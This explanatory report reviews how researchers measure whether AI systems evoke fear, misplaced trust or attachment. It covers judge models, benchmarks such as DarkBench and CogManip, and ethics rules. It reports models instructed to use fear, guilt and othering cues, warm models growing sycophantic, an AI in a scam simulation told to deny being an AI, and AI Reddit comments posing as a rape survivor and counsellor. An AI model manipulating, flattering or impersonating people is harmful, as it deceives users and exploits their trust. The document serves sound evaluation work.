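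To see whether people would act on their attachment, the researchers told them at the end that the servers would shut down. They could finish at once or say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time without extra pay. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of chats as after a single session, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one or the other.

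Yet the warm versions didn't get more goodbyes overall than the cold ones, even though people said they were more attached to the warm ones. Many users of the coldest version said goodbye, and 15.8% of them felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps some were being polite or hoped for a warmer ending. As with the donations to the pessimistic chatbots, the same act can have different causes.

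The trial measured attachment more than trust. The two can differ, since someone can be attached to a friend and still not trust him enough to lend him money. An article from Harvard's D3 institute lists four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, seeking comfort under stress, and drawing enough security from the relationship to explore the world.

The evidence on reliance comes closer to showing undeserved trust. Warm versions made people rely on the AI a little more, but participants didn't find them more helpful. In separate automated tests, warmer settings made the model much more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. So people may have relied more on an AI whose advice was, if anything, worse. To confirm this, researchers would have to check the advice participants received and whether they followed the bad parts.

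Participants also discussed with the AI whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues are reporting those results separately. The results should help show whether people who feel attached to an AI are also easier for it to influence.

### Seeming empathic is not the same as being trusted

A system that seems to understand people's feelings has an advantage in winning their trust. Trust differs from perceived empathy, though, because it involves relying on someone at some risk, not just judging how they respond to a feeling.

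*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human replies to Reddit posts by people seeking support. Raters gave replies from three AI models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for replies from people with a background in psychology. The researchers also labelled ten tactics in the replies, such as giving advice or describing a similar experience.

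Most AI replies followed the same template. They began by restating the person's problem and saying the feelings made sense, then alternated advice and information with more reassurance. The template fitted 83% to 90% of the AI replies but 40% of the human ones. Because the researchers had designed it using these replies, they also tested it on replies from three newer models and on popular Reddit comments. It fitted 60% to 83% of the newer models' replies and 6% of the Reddit comments.

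Gueorguieva and colleagues write that the opening of the template builds rapport and trust, but they didn't measure trust. Their raters read single replies and had no reason to rely on the writer. A reader can find a reply kind without trusting its advice. In earlier research that the paper describes, people rated the same reply as less empathic when they thought an AI wrote it, so the AI in the scam simulation probably benefited from passing as human.

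Some trust scales do not clearly separate trust from perceived empathy. In the scam simulation, two of the three statements about emotional trust said that the partner would want to listen. A partner that seemed empathic would score well on both, even if participants doubted that it would keep a promise. The AI's lead in emotional trust may therefore largely reflect its skill as a listener.

Perceived empathy may also fade as people get used to an AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the template after several conversations. In Kirk's trial, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions. This fits the idea, but nobody checked whether repetitive replies caused the drop.

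A longer experiment could separate perceived empathy from trust by randomly varying both the warmth of the AI's wording and the accuracy of its advice. Each day, participants would rate the AI's empathy and decide whether to follow its advice, with a small sum of money at stake. If warm wording raised the empathy ratings but didn't lead people to follow more bad advice, the AI would have seemed kinder without gaining undeserved trust.

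## Judging the AI's output without asking people what they feel

Kirk's month-long trial needed thousands of people, and no company will repeat a trial that large for every new version of a model. Most tests therefore replace people with a computer program that scores the AI's text for fear, guilt or manipulation, which takes minutes and costs very little. These scores describe the wording, so how well they stand in for people's feelings depends on how the program calculates them.

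### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest programs count words. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, a widely used list, marks each of 14,182 words 1 or 0 for eight emotions, including fear, anger and trust, and for positive and negative sentiment. Online workers' answers about each word determined the marks. To score a message for fear, the program looks up every word and divides the number of fear words by the total. A message of 120 words with six fear words scores 5%.

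In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used this list to study AI editing. They had three AI models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. When the students revised their own essays, the density of words for each emotion typically changed by less than 5%. The models' general revisions raised positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. The paper's introduction calls this roughly a doubling, which is more than these figures show. A word list suits this study because the researchers wanted to know how the wording changed. They didn't measure whether the revised essays stirred readers more.

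Word lists don't account for context. "There is no danger of fire" may score as frightening, while "The doctor has your results and wants to see you today" may contain no fear words from the list.

Emotion classifiers handle context better because they are trained on texts that people have labelled, and so learn which combinations of words go with which label. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (Sahler and Jentzsch, 2025) used a classifier to check whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could write in a requested emotion. The model responded to 80 questions and writing tasks in each of six emotions, and the classifier assigned an emotion to each of the 480 responses. The study used an F1 score to measure how well these matched the requested emotions. The score penalises both false alarms and misses, and its maximum is 1. It ranged from 0.457 for the worst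 prompt to 0.785 for the best, which included examples written by people. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

But even a perfect score would show only that the AI can express an emotion. When the researchers asked the model to give the chemical formula of gold in a disgusted tone, it wrote, "Ugh, the chemical formula for gold is Au. Disgusting!" A classifier can correctly label that as disgust, though a reader is unlikely to feel any. The angry version called the questioner an ignorant fool, which might well make someone angry but might also amuse them.

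Another problem is that this classifier was trained partly on GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 Reddit comments labelled by online workers. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict what bystanders think a writer felt, which may differ from what the writer felt and from what a reader would feel. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues) lists 14 earlier emotion datasets, only one of which took its labels from the people who had the feelings.

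### Models that predict people's ratings

A tester can also ask a language model to rate a message as a participant would. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' ratings of words and pictures with existing ratings from large groups of people. Each model answered the original questions in 20 separate runs. For words, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust, 0.90 for valence, and 0.79 for arousal.

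Alrasheed, Alghihab and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images*, found something similar when GPT-4 rated 730 pictures, with correlations of 0.87 for valence and 0.72 for arousal. They suggest using such models to help select and validate material for emotion experiments.

GPT-4 did less well in their other test, which had it sort the same pictures into three levels of valence and three of arousal. It matched people's ratings 77% of the time for valence but only 57% for arousal. People had rated 59% of the pictures as stimulating, so answering "stimulated" every time would have done slightly better on arousal.

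High correlations are also easier to get when the material varies widely. These pictures ranged from babies and landscapes to spiders and cruelty to animals, and a model can get most of them in the right order without any subtlety. A tester who compares 20 versions of the baby monitor warning has a harder problem, because all of them are somewhat frightening. If the correlation is *r* across the full range, and the new material varies only *u* times as much, the expected correlation is:

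*r*′ = *ur* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.25, this gives 0.46, assuming the model's errors stay the same size. So a model that predicts ratings very well across a picture library might be mediocre at predicting which warning is scarier. The published ratings may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the correlations.

Ogg and colleagues found that the models' ratings of each item varied less than people's did, which could distort hit rates. If a message terrifies a third of its readers and bores the rest, ratings from 20 model runs that all fall near the average would make it look as if every reader were mildly uneasy.

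Shu and colleagues set a different task, and the models did much worse. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people described an experience and named their own emotion, hid the emotion word, and asked 14 language models to fill it in. In one post, the hidden word was "afraid". The writer had just got a part in a film and was afraid because the director didn't know the writer had no acting experience. The models seldom found the exact word, although some identified the basic emotions behind it. Even at their best, they sometimes chose an emotion that fitted the textbook definition and missed what the writer's situation implied.

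Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The posts contained 251 different emotion words, and "scared" would count as an error where the writer had put "afraid". To allow for this, Shu and colleagues also compared the basic emotions that the NRC list assigns to each word, but the task remained difficult.

The main reason is probably that an average rating removes whatever is peculiar to one person, while a post about one's own life consists largely of such peculiarities. Most people would be pleased to get a film role, but this person was afraid. A language model may therefore predict a crowd's reaction to a fixed message better than one user's reaction in a private chat. Both lines of research used models released in 2024 or earlier, so current systems may do better at either task. Neither tested how readers feel about messages that an AI wrote to affect them, which is the case that matters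 most here.

### Google DeepMind's count of manipulative cues

A third kind of program, called a judge model, is a language model with written instructions for spotting particular tactics. Akbulut and colleagues used one in their study of 10,101 people and also measured what those people believed and did afterwards. Their study is therefore the best check so far on whether counting emotional appeals reveals their effects.

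The project consisted of nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate:** Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Given only a goal:** The model had the same kind of hidden goal, with instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
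- **Cards:** Participants read one-sided arguments on cards and didn't talk to an AI.

Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser or stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, and could consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants about the deception afterwards.

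The judge looked for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group of people ("othering"), casting doubt on the person's surroundings (such as the news media), casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. An appeal to fear counted only if it exaggerated a danger or made one up. That definition suits a study of manipulation, but it excludes accurate warnings, however frightening. The judge also had to work out from the text whether a danger was exaggerated.

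The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt. These figures come only from the policy studies, because the researchers had validated the judge only on policy.

A rate per reply can also understate how many users see a cue. If each person received five replies and cues occurred at random, about 84% of people in the first group and 37% in the second would see at least one. The true shares are probably lower, because cues tend to cluster in some conversations.

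### How good was the judge?

The judge was right on 94.8% of the clear examples that outside experts had labelled. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of the replies it flagged contained one.

The researchers then assembled a harder set, with up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On this set, the judge agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time, and the raters rejected about 30% of the cues it reported. When experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with the lay raters was −0.046, slightly worse than chance.

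Akbulut and colleagues infer from this that the judge's concept of the cues is more stable than laypeople's. They may be right, but 0.15 is very weak agreement. Borderline cases may have no settled answer as to whether a reply appeals to fear or merely mentions a danger.

The comparison between 30.3% and 8.8% is more reliable than either number alone, because the same judge scored both groups. The judge also seems to rarely flag ordinary text by mistake. In simulated chats where the model's only task was to help someone reach a decision, it found cues in 1.9% of replies.

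### More cues, similar results

The table shows how many people in each condition changed their opinion or acted on it. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards. "Grew more convinced" covers everyone else and counts those who moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Cards |
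|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Grew more convinced | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Grew more convinced | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
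| Grew more convinced | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In finance, the odds of changing sides were 3.44 times as high after talking to the model instructed to manipulate as after reading the cards. The ratio was 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health.

In the policy studies, instructing the AI to manipulate people more than tripled the rate of cues but made no detectable difference to any outcome. A tester who had only the transcripts would have expected a large gap between the two versions, but people's opinions showed almost none. The version given only a goal was still meant to persuade people, and ordinary arguments may have produced most of the effect in both.

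The instruction mattered more in finance and health. In finance, it made people more likely to become more convinced. In health, it raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, while the version with only a goal did no better than the cards and sometimes did worse. That may be because people found this version unhelpful on health. Participants rated its helpfulness there at 2.71 out of 5, compared with 4.25 in policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training made it stick rigidly to its instructions. They didn't count cues in finance or health, so the study can't show whether manipulative wording explains the differences there.

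### Did appeals to fear backfire?

Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual conversations. People were less likely to change their beliefs in chats where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in chats where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. None of the cues was significantly associated with what people did.

It is tempting to conclude that frightening people makes them dig in. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the cues within a chat, so the AI may have appealed to fear more often when someone was already resisting. Here is an invented example in which fear has no effect at all:

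| | People | Chats with a fear appeal | Share who change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | 100 | 20 | 60% |
| Stubborn | 100 | 60 | 20% |

Of the 80 people who received a fear appeal, 24 (30%) changed their minds, compared with 56 of the 120 (47%) who did not receive one. Fear appeals seem to lower the share of people who change their minds by 17 percentage points, but only because stubborn people received them more often.

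*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for this explanation. In its conversations between AI models and simulated users, emotional blackmail appeared mainly in the later turns. A model may turn to emotional pressure after its other arguments have failed, or it may follow the same sequence whoever it is talking to. We can't tell which from the timing alone.

The policy issue could also matter. Each country's policy studies used three issues, and people may be harder to persuade on those that invite appeals to fear, such as facial recognition by the police. Chat length is a weaker explanation. Longer chats give the AI more chances to use every cue, so length alone would tend to push all the associations in the same direction, but the associations for fear and maligning went in opposite directions.

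The comparison between conditions provides better evidence, because the researchers randomised the conditions. If appeals to fear and guilt strongly reduced persuasion, the model told to use manipulative cues should have persuaded fewer people than the model given only a goal, but in the policy domain it persuaded about as many. This is evidence against a large backfire effect, though it isn't decisive, because more maligning could have offset any persuasion lost to the fear appeals.

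A direct test would randomly assign which cue the AI may use in each chat and when. Researchers could also learn something from existing transcripts by looking only at the AI's first reply, which it writes before the person can argue with it.

### The question nobody asked

The researchers didn't ask participants whether the fear appeals had frightened them, which makes all of these explanations harder to judge. Their published questionnaires don't mention fear, guilt or anger. They cover participants' knowledge of AI, financial literacy, and attitudes to AI, risk and health. Participants also rated the chatbot on eight qualities, such as whether it was knowledgeable, balanced or repetitive.

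The closest measure of emotion is agreement with the statement "I enjoyed my conversation with the AI chatbot." In the policy studies, average agreement was 4.09 out of 5 when the model had instructions to manipulate and 4.08 when it had only a goal. This suggests that the extra cues didn't spoil the conversation or upset many people badly. But people can enjoy being frightened, as they do with horror films, so these ratings can't rule out that some people were afraid.

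The link between fear appeals and weaker persuasion therefore has at least two possible explanations. The appeals may have frightened people and put them off, or they may have frightened nobody and wasted a reply that could have contained a good argument. King writes that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images next. Asking participants to rate their emotions on a few sliders at the end of each chat would add about a minute to those experiments.

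### Simulated users

Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model play the participant. They told it to act well or poorly informed about the subject, and easy or hard to convince.

| Share of replies with a cue | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Given only a goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation more than doubled both rates. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave in a chat. They also note that they can prompt the model more aggressively in a simulation than would be acceptable with real people, which could explain some of the increase. The ratio between the two conditions was similar, at 2.9 in the simulation and 3.4 with real people. On this evidence, simulated users are more reliable for comparing two versions of a system than for estimating how often either would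 manipulate a real person.

CogManip used simulated users to estimate the effects of manipulation. Yue and colleagues gave 13 models 1,000 scenarios each, such as comforting someone or advising on a purchase. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, then scored 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10 and the user's resistance from 0 to 1. Emotional blackmail had the strongest negative correlation with the user's resistance of any strategy, at −0.81.

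Akbulut and colleagues found roughly the opposite in real people, with appeals to fear and guilt associated with less belief change. The cues aren't identical, but there are good reasons to trust the human result more. In the simulation, one model both played the user and scored the user's resistance, so its results may reflect an assumption that people give in to blackmail. The written descriptions of the simulated users also included psychological vulnerabilities, which the model may simply have acted out.

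Yue and colleagues also calculated the correlation from averages rather than individual conversations. They averaged the scores for each model in each of five types of scenario, which gave 65 points. If models use more emotional tactics on lonely characters in the emotional support scenarios, and those characters also yield more easily, the averages would show a strong correlation even if those tactics never changed anyone's mind.

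The same benchmark gives more convincing evidence about what models attempt. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for emotional blackmail rose by 0.36 points when Yue and colleagues told it to pursue goals such as steering the user or prolonging the chat, and fell by 1.03 when they told it to respect the user's autonomy. The simulated users' resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed with either instruction.

### What the benchmarks score

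*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares models using a fixed set of 660 prompts designed to draw out six "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users for someone else's benefit. Each of 14 models answered every prompt once, and three judge models checked the replies. On average, 48% of the replies showed the pattern that the prompt was meant to elicit, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

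The 48% average is a poor measure of emotional manipulation. The most common pattern, at 79%, was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it. Sycophancy was the least common, at 13%. The category nearest to emotion is "user retention", in which a chatbot tries to make friends with the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is. It appeared in 77% of replies, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. No category covers fear, guilt or outrage. The prompts were deliberately provocative, so the average isn't an estimate of how often users meet these patterns. Companies have since replaced all the models.

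Using three judges was wise because the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two when checking whether Gemini models favoured their own brand. A company that uses one of its own models to grade the others could unintentionally inflate their scores.

CogManip is newer and covers emotional blackmail and dependency, but its total score also includes 13 other strategies. Of the 13 models tested, only DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 scored above 30 out of 150. Emotional blackmail averaged less than 1 point out of 10 across all models, so these totals mostly reflect other tactics, such as flattery and concealed aims. The judge also read the models' private reasoning, so a model could score points for a plan that the user never saw.

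Other tests measure only whether a model will try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, such as support for radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Researchers can establish this without human readers, because a refusal is visible in the text and a model can't frighten people with a message it refuses to write.

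### Where substitutes are useful

These methods are well suited to measuring how a system tries to evoke emotions. A judge model can estimate how often a system appeals to fear, whether a new version does so more than the last one, and whether an instruction to respect users makes such appeals less frequent. To compare scores over time, the tester has to keep the judge, the prompts and the simulated users the same, because a different judge could change the score even if the system hasn't changed.

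Substitutes for human ratings can also screen material for a later experiment. If an AI has written 500 warnings and the budget allows human ratings of only 20, predicted ratings can help choose which 20. The predictions need only put the warnings in roughly the right order, since a mistake just means that a weaker warning takes a stronger one's place in the experiment. But screening would be a poor way to show that a system is harmless, because it may exclude messages that frighten people without using fearful words.

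None of the methods can establish that a person felt afraid, how strongly, or whether the feeling was fear rather than anger at the AI. For that, a tester needs at least some human ratings, but a small random sample can correct a large number of predictions. Suppose a model predicts an average fear of 40 out of 100 for 1,000 messages. People then rate 50 of them, picked at random, and report an average of 31, where the model had predicted 42. The model was 11 points too high on those 50, so the best estimate for all 1,000 is:

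40 + (31 − 42) = 29

If the model's errors on individual messages have a standard deviation of 14, this estimate has a standard error of about 14 ÷ √50 ≈ 2 points. Without the 50 human ratings, the tester would have reported 40 and could not have known it was too high.

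## What a test may do to its participants

To find out whether an AI system can frighten people, researchers have to expose people to its attempts. Unlike a judge model, a person can be harmed by reading threatening messages, and might lose sleep over just one. Ethical rules limit how much fear, outrage or misplaced trust a test may cause, and those limits affect what the test can measure.

### The main rules

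American rules for research on people rest on three principles from the 1979 Belmont Report (US health department, *Read the Belmont Report*): respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, and protecting those who can't decide freely. Beneficence means keeping risks as small and benefits as large as possible. Justice means sharing the burdens fairly. The report warns against choosing people because they are easy to manipulate. Researchers who study manipulation might be tempted to do this, since lonely or desperate people would give the clearest results.

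Researchers may hide part of a study's purpose if doing so is necessary, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan for debriefing, which means explaining the study to participants afterwards. They must still answer direct questions about the research truthfully.

"Minimal risk" means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* page interprets this as no more emotional arousal or stress than people typically experience in everyday life. That allows a fair amount of fear and anger, since the news evokes both every day. An ethics board can also approve a study that exceeds minimal risk if the knowledge is important enough.

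Some studies are exempt from full ethics review in the US because they use only "benign behavioral interventions". According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3)*, the interventions must be brief, harmless and painless, and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. Researchers must also have no reason to expect that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. If a study involves deception, participants must agree in advance to being misled.

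An advisory committee to HHS (2017) recommended that this exemption allow mild, passing discomfort, such as the stress of a timed task, but that the intervention take no more than a few hours on a single day. Showing people photographs of mildly sad or frightened faces would qualify, but a simulated dating app on which every student is eventually rejected would not, because many would feel ashamed or humiliated. Studies that attach sensors to the body don't qualify, so an otherwise exempt test of fear would lose the exemption if it added a heart monitor.

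The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) sets further rules on deception, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. The association was still revising its code in August 2026, according to its convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*.

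### Fear, outrage and trust under these rules

A test of mild fear is the easiest to justify. Researchers could tell adults that they will read some worrying messages, some of which may be false, then show them a warning about an invented brand of baby monitor and ask how afraid they feel. This would probably qualify for the exemption. The main danger is that someone closes the page halfway through and never learns the warning was false, so the researchers should also send the explanation to people who drop out.

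Strong outrage is harder to fit under the exemption, because outraging people almost by definition offends them. Such a test would normally need a board's review, though the board might still judge the risk minimal if the material resembled ordinary news. The association's rule would forbid researchers from inventing an atrocity that they expect to cause severe distress. They could use a real injustice instead, which avoids that deception but may leave participants angry at real people long after the test. A petty wrong by a fictional company is safer but less outrageous.

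When a test evokes misplaced trust, participants may enjoy the conversations. The harm comes later, if they have revealed too much or feel foolish when they learn the truth. A test that takes days to build trust also falls outside the exemption, because the intervention would last more than a day. A board would have to consider how attached people might become, who would read their secrets, and how they would feel about losing what they had thought was a friend.

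For all three targets, live conversations make it harder for an ethics board to predict how a test will affect participants. Ruiz-Osta, Montoro and Cristobal-Fransi (2026), in *Responsible Stimulus Selection in Neuromarketing*, point out that standard emotional material comes with earlier viewers' ratings, so a board can anticipate how participants will react. New material has no such ratings. An AI system that writes a different message for every reader is an extreme case, because a board can approve its instructions but can't read the conversations in advance. Researchers could filter the replies or let the AI choose only from approved ones, but this would restrict the ability to adapt that they want to test.

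### How people fare afterwards

Most people seem to cope well with upsetting studies. In *Trauma and Sex Surveys Meet Minimal Risk Standards* (2012), Yeater, Miller and colleagues had 504 students answer either questions about trauma and sex or tests of mental ability. The trauma and sex questions caused slightly more negative emotion, but the average was very low in both groups. Students found those questions less mentally taxing than the tests, and rated everyday stresses as more distressing than either version of the study.

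*Does It Hurt to Ask?*, a meta-analysis by Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015), covered about 74,000 participants in trauma research. They typically felt some distress at the time, but it wasn't extreme, and most didn't regret taking part. This is reassuring about asking people to remember something painful, but it is weaker evidence about an AI system that is trying to upset them. An average also may not reflect the few people who react badly, as one participant did when the chatbot Jessie reminded them of a former girlfriend's suicide threats.

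Researchers who induce sadness therefore often screen people beforehand and try to cheer them up afterwards. Mitchell (2016), in *Phenomenological Characteristics of Autobiographical Memories*, had students read 60 increasingly bleak statements, ending with one about wanting to fall asleep and never wake up. The information sheet told them to expect a negative mood induction. Mitchell excluded twelve people with current symptoms of depression and referred depressed students to support. The others received a positive mood induction and a full debriefing at the end. But Mitchell describes measuring mood only before and after the negative statements, so we can't tell whether the positive induction worked.

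Other evidence suggests that moods can be repaired. Recalling positive memories reduced negative feeling in the meta-analysis by Fernández-Pérez and colleagues, and neutral tasks were enough to return students to normal between inductions in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A tester could check whether the repair worked by asking participants about the target emotion again afterward, and could offer more help to anyone still well above their starting level.

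Cheering people up doesn't correct a false belief, though, and debriefing may not fully correct it either. In a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. After the researchers explained that the scores were made up, people who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than people who had received low scores did. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained how beliefs can outlast the evidence for them. A reader who learns that a battery warning was fictional may likewise stay uneasy about her own baby monitor.

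Akbulut and colleagues debriefed their participants more carefully than is usual. At the end of their manipulation experiments, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. A quiz can confirm that people understood the investment funds and food supplements were fictional, but not that their opinions returned to what they were before the experiment.

Debriefing can also hurt participants. The committee advising HHS expected many students in the dating study to feel humiliated both when the date rejected them and when they learned the truth. This is a particular problem for tests of trust, because learning the truth will hurt participants more if the AI system was better at winning their trust.

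### The scam simulation's safeguards

Gressel and colleagues faced this problem in their seven-day simulation of a romance scam, in which participants believed that their AI partner was human. Their safeguards make a useful model for longer tests:

| Stage | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Before the study | Screen volunteers for acute distress, exclude anyone under 18, and explain that the researchers can't disclose everything in advance. Train staff, including with a simulated emergency. |
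| During the chats | Allow only platonic text conversations. Search messages from both sides for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and sort alerts into mild, moderate and severe. |
| Twice a day | Have a research assistant review the chats. |
| After a moderate alert | Pause both chats, phone the participant the same day and offer withdrawal. |
| After a severe alert | End the session immediately and refer the participant to counselling. |
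| At the end | Explain the deception from a script and offer to delete the participant's data. |

The ethics board accepted the deception partly because people who chat online often can't be sure who they are talking to, so it judged that the study added no more risk than ordinary messaging. That argument is reasonable for a single chat but less convincing for a week with a partner designed to win trust, which is not an ordinary experience.

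No distress events occurred, but 32 people are too few to show that such a study is safe. If one person in 30 reacted badly, a study of that size would have no bad reactions about a third of the time. Keyword alerts can also miss someone who is becoming attached, because affectionate messages don't look like distress. After the reveal, one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The questionnaire at that point had questions about surprise and what people had liked or disliked, but none about their mood.

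The study was also in tension with the Belmont rule on direct questions. The AI had instructions to deny being an AI. One participant asked whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its claim to be typing between work projects. The chat partners had introduced themselves as members of the study team, so a participant might reasonably have expected an honest answer, though the researchers could reply that the question was put to a chat partner and not to them. Under a gentler rule, the AI could change the subject once but would have to end the deception if the person asked again. Some participants would then leave early or learn the truth, and the test would be less realistic.

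### Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. A program classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a list. In one experiment, the program hid some of the positive posts by users' friends, and in the other, it hid some of the negative ones. Each time the feed loaded, a post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

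People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts showed the reverse pattern. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting even the largest effect with 80% power would take about 39,000 people per group.

The researchers counted words, so they didn't show that anyone felt happier or sadder. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may leave a cheerful remark out of a post simply to be tactful.

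Facebook hadn't asked these people to take part or told them afterwards. The paper argued that they had consented by accepting the company's data policy when they opened their accounts. Forbes then reported that the policy hadn't mentioned research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University's ethics board had decided that it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment for the company's own purposes.

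In July 2014, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an expression of concern about the paper but did not retract it. The journal acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the federal rules, but said that the company's practices may not have been "fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent".

Kramer, who worked at Facebook, explained that the team wanted to test a common worry that friends' good news makes people feel worse. He apologised for how the paper described the research and for any anxiety it caused. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and five colleagues defended the experiment in *Nature*. They argued that Facebook already filtered everyone's feed, and that punishing a company for publishing an experiment would encourage others to keep theirs secret.

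The defenders are probably right that the average risk was tiny. But the researchers took no steps to exclude people who were depressed, and some people could have been badly affected even if the average effect was tiny. The lack of consent is also a separate problem from the size of the risk. Facebook could have asked for volunteers for unspecified changes to their feeds, and could certainly have told people afterwards. The argument about secrecy is a good reason to hold unpublished experiments to the same standard rather than to lower it.

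### The AI comments on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum with millions of members, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there for months. People on the forum post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could earn deltas from people who didn't know they were part of an experiment.

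The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments, using three kinds of AI system. The first received only the post. The second also received guesses about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had made from the author's earlier posts. They trained the third on comments that had earned deltas. In a draft paper, they reported deltas for 17%, 18% and 9% of comments respectively, compared with about 3% for ordinary users.

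In some comments, the AI posed as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. These invented identities could win unearned sympathy and trust, though the researchers measured only changes of opinion, not feelings. One prompt to the model included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments but defended the study. They argued that asking for consent would have made the study unrealistic, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could do with the same tools. They had also read each comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful.

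The moderators replied that people came to the forum to talk to other people and had never agreed to be test subjects. They also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with posts from the same forum without posting any AI comments there. Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations she had seen. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

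A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan beforehand and advised the researchers to justify the study better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university first said that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. After the protests, the researchers agreed not to publish.

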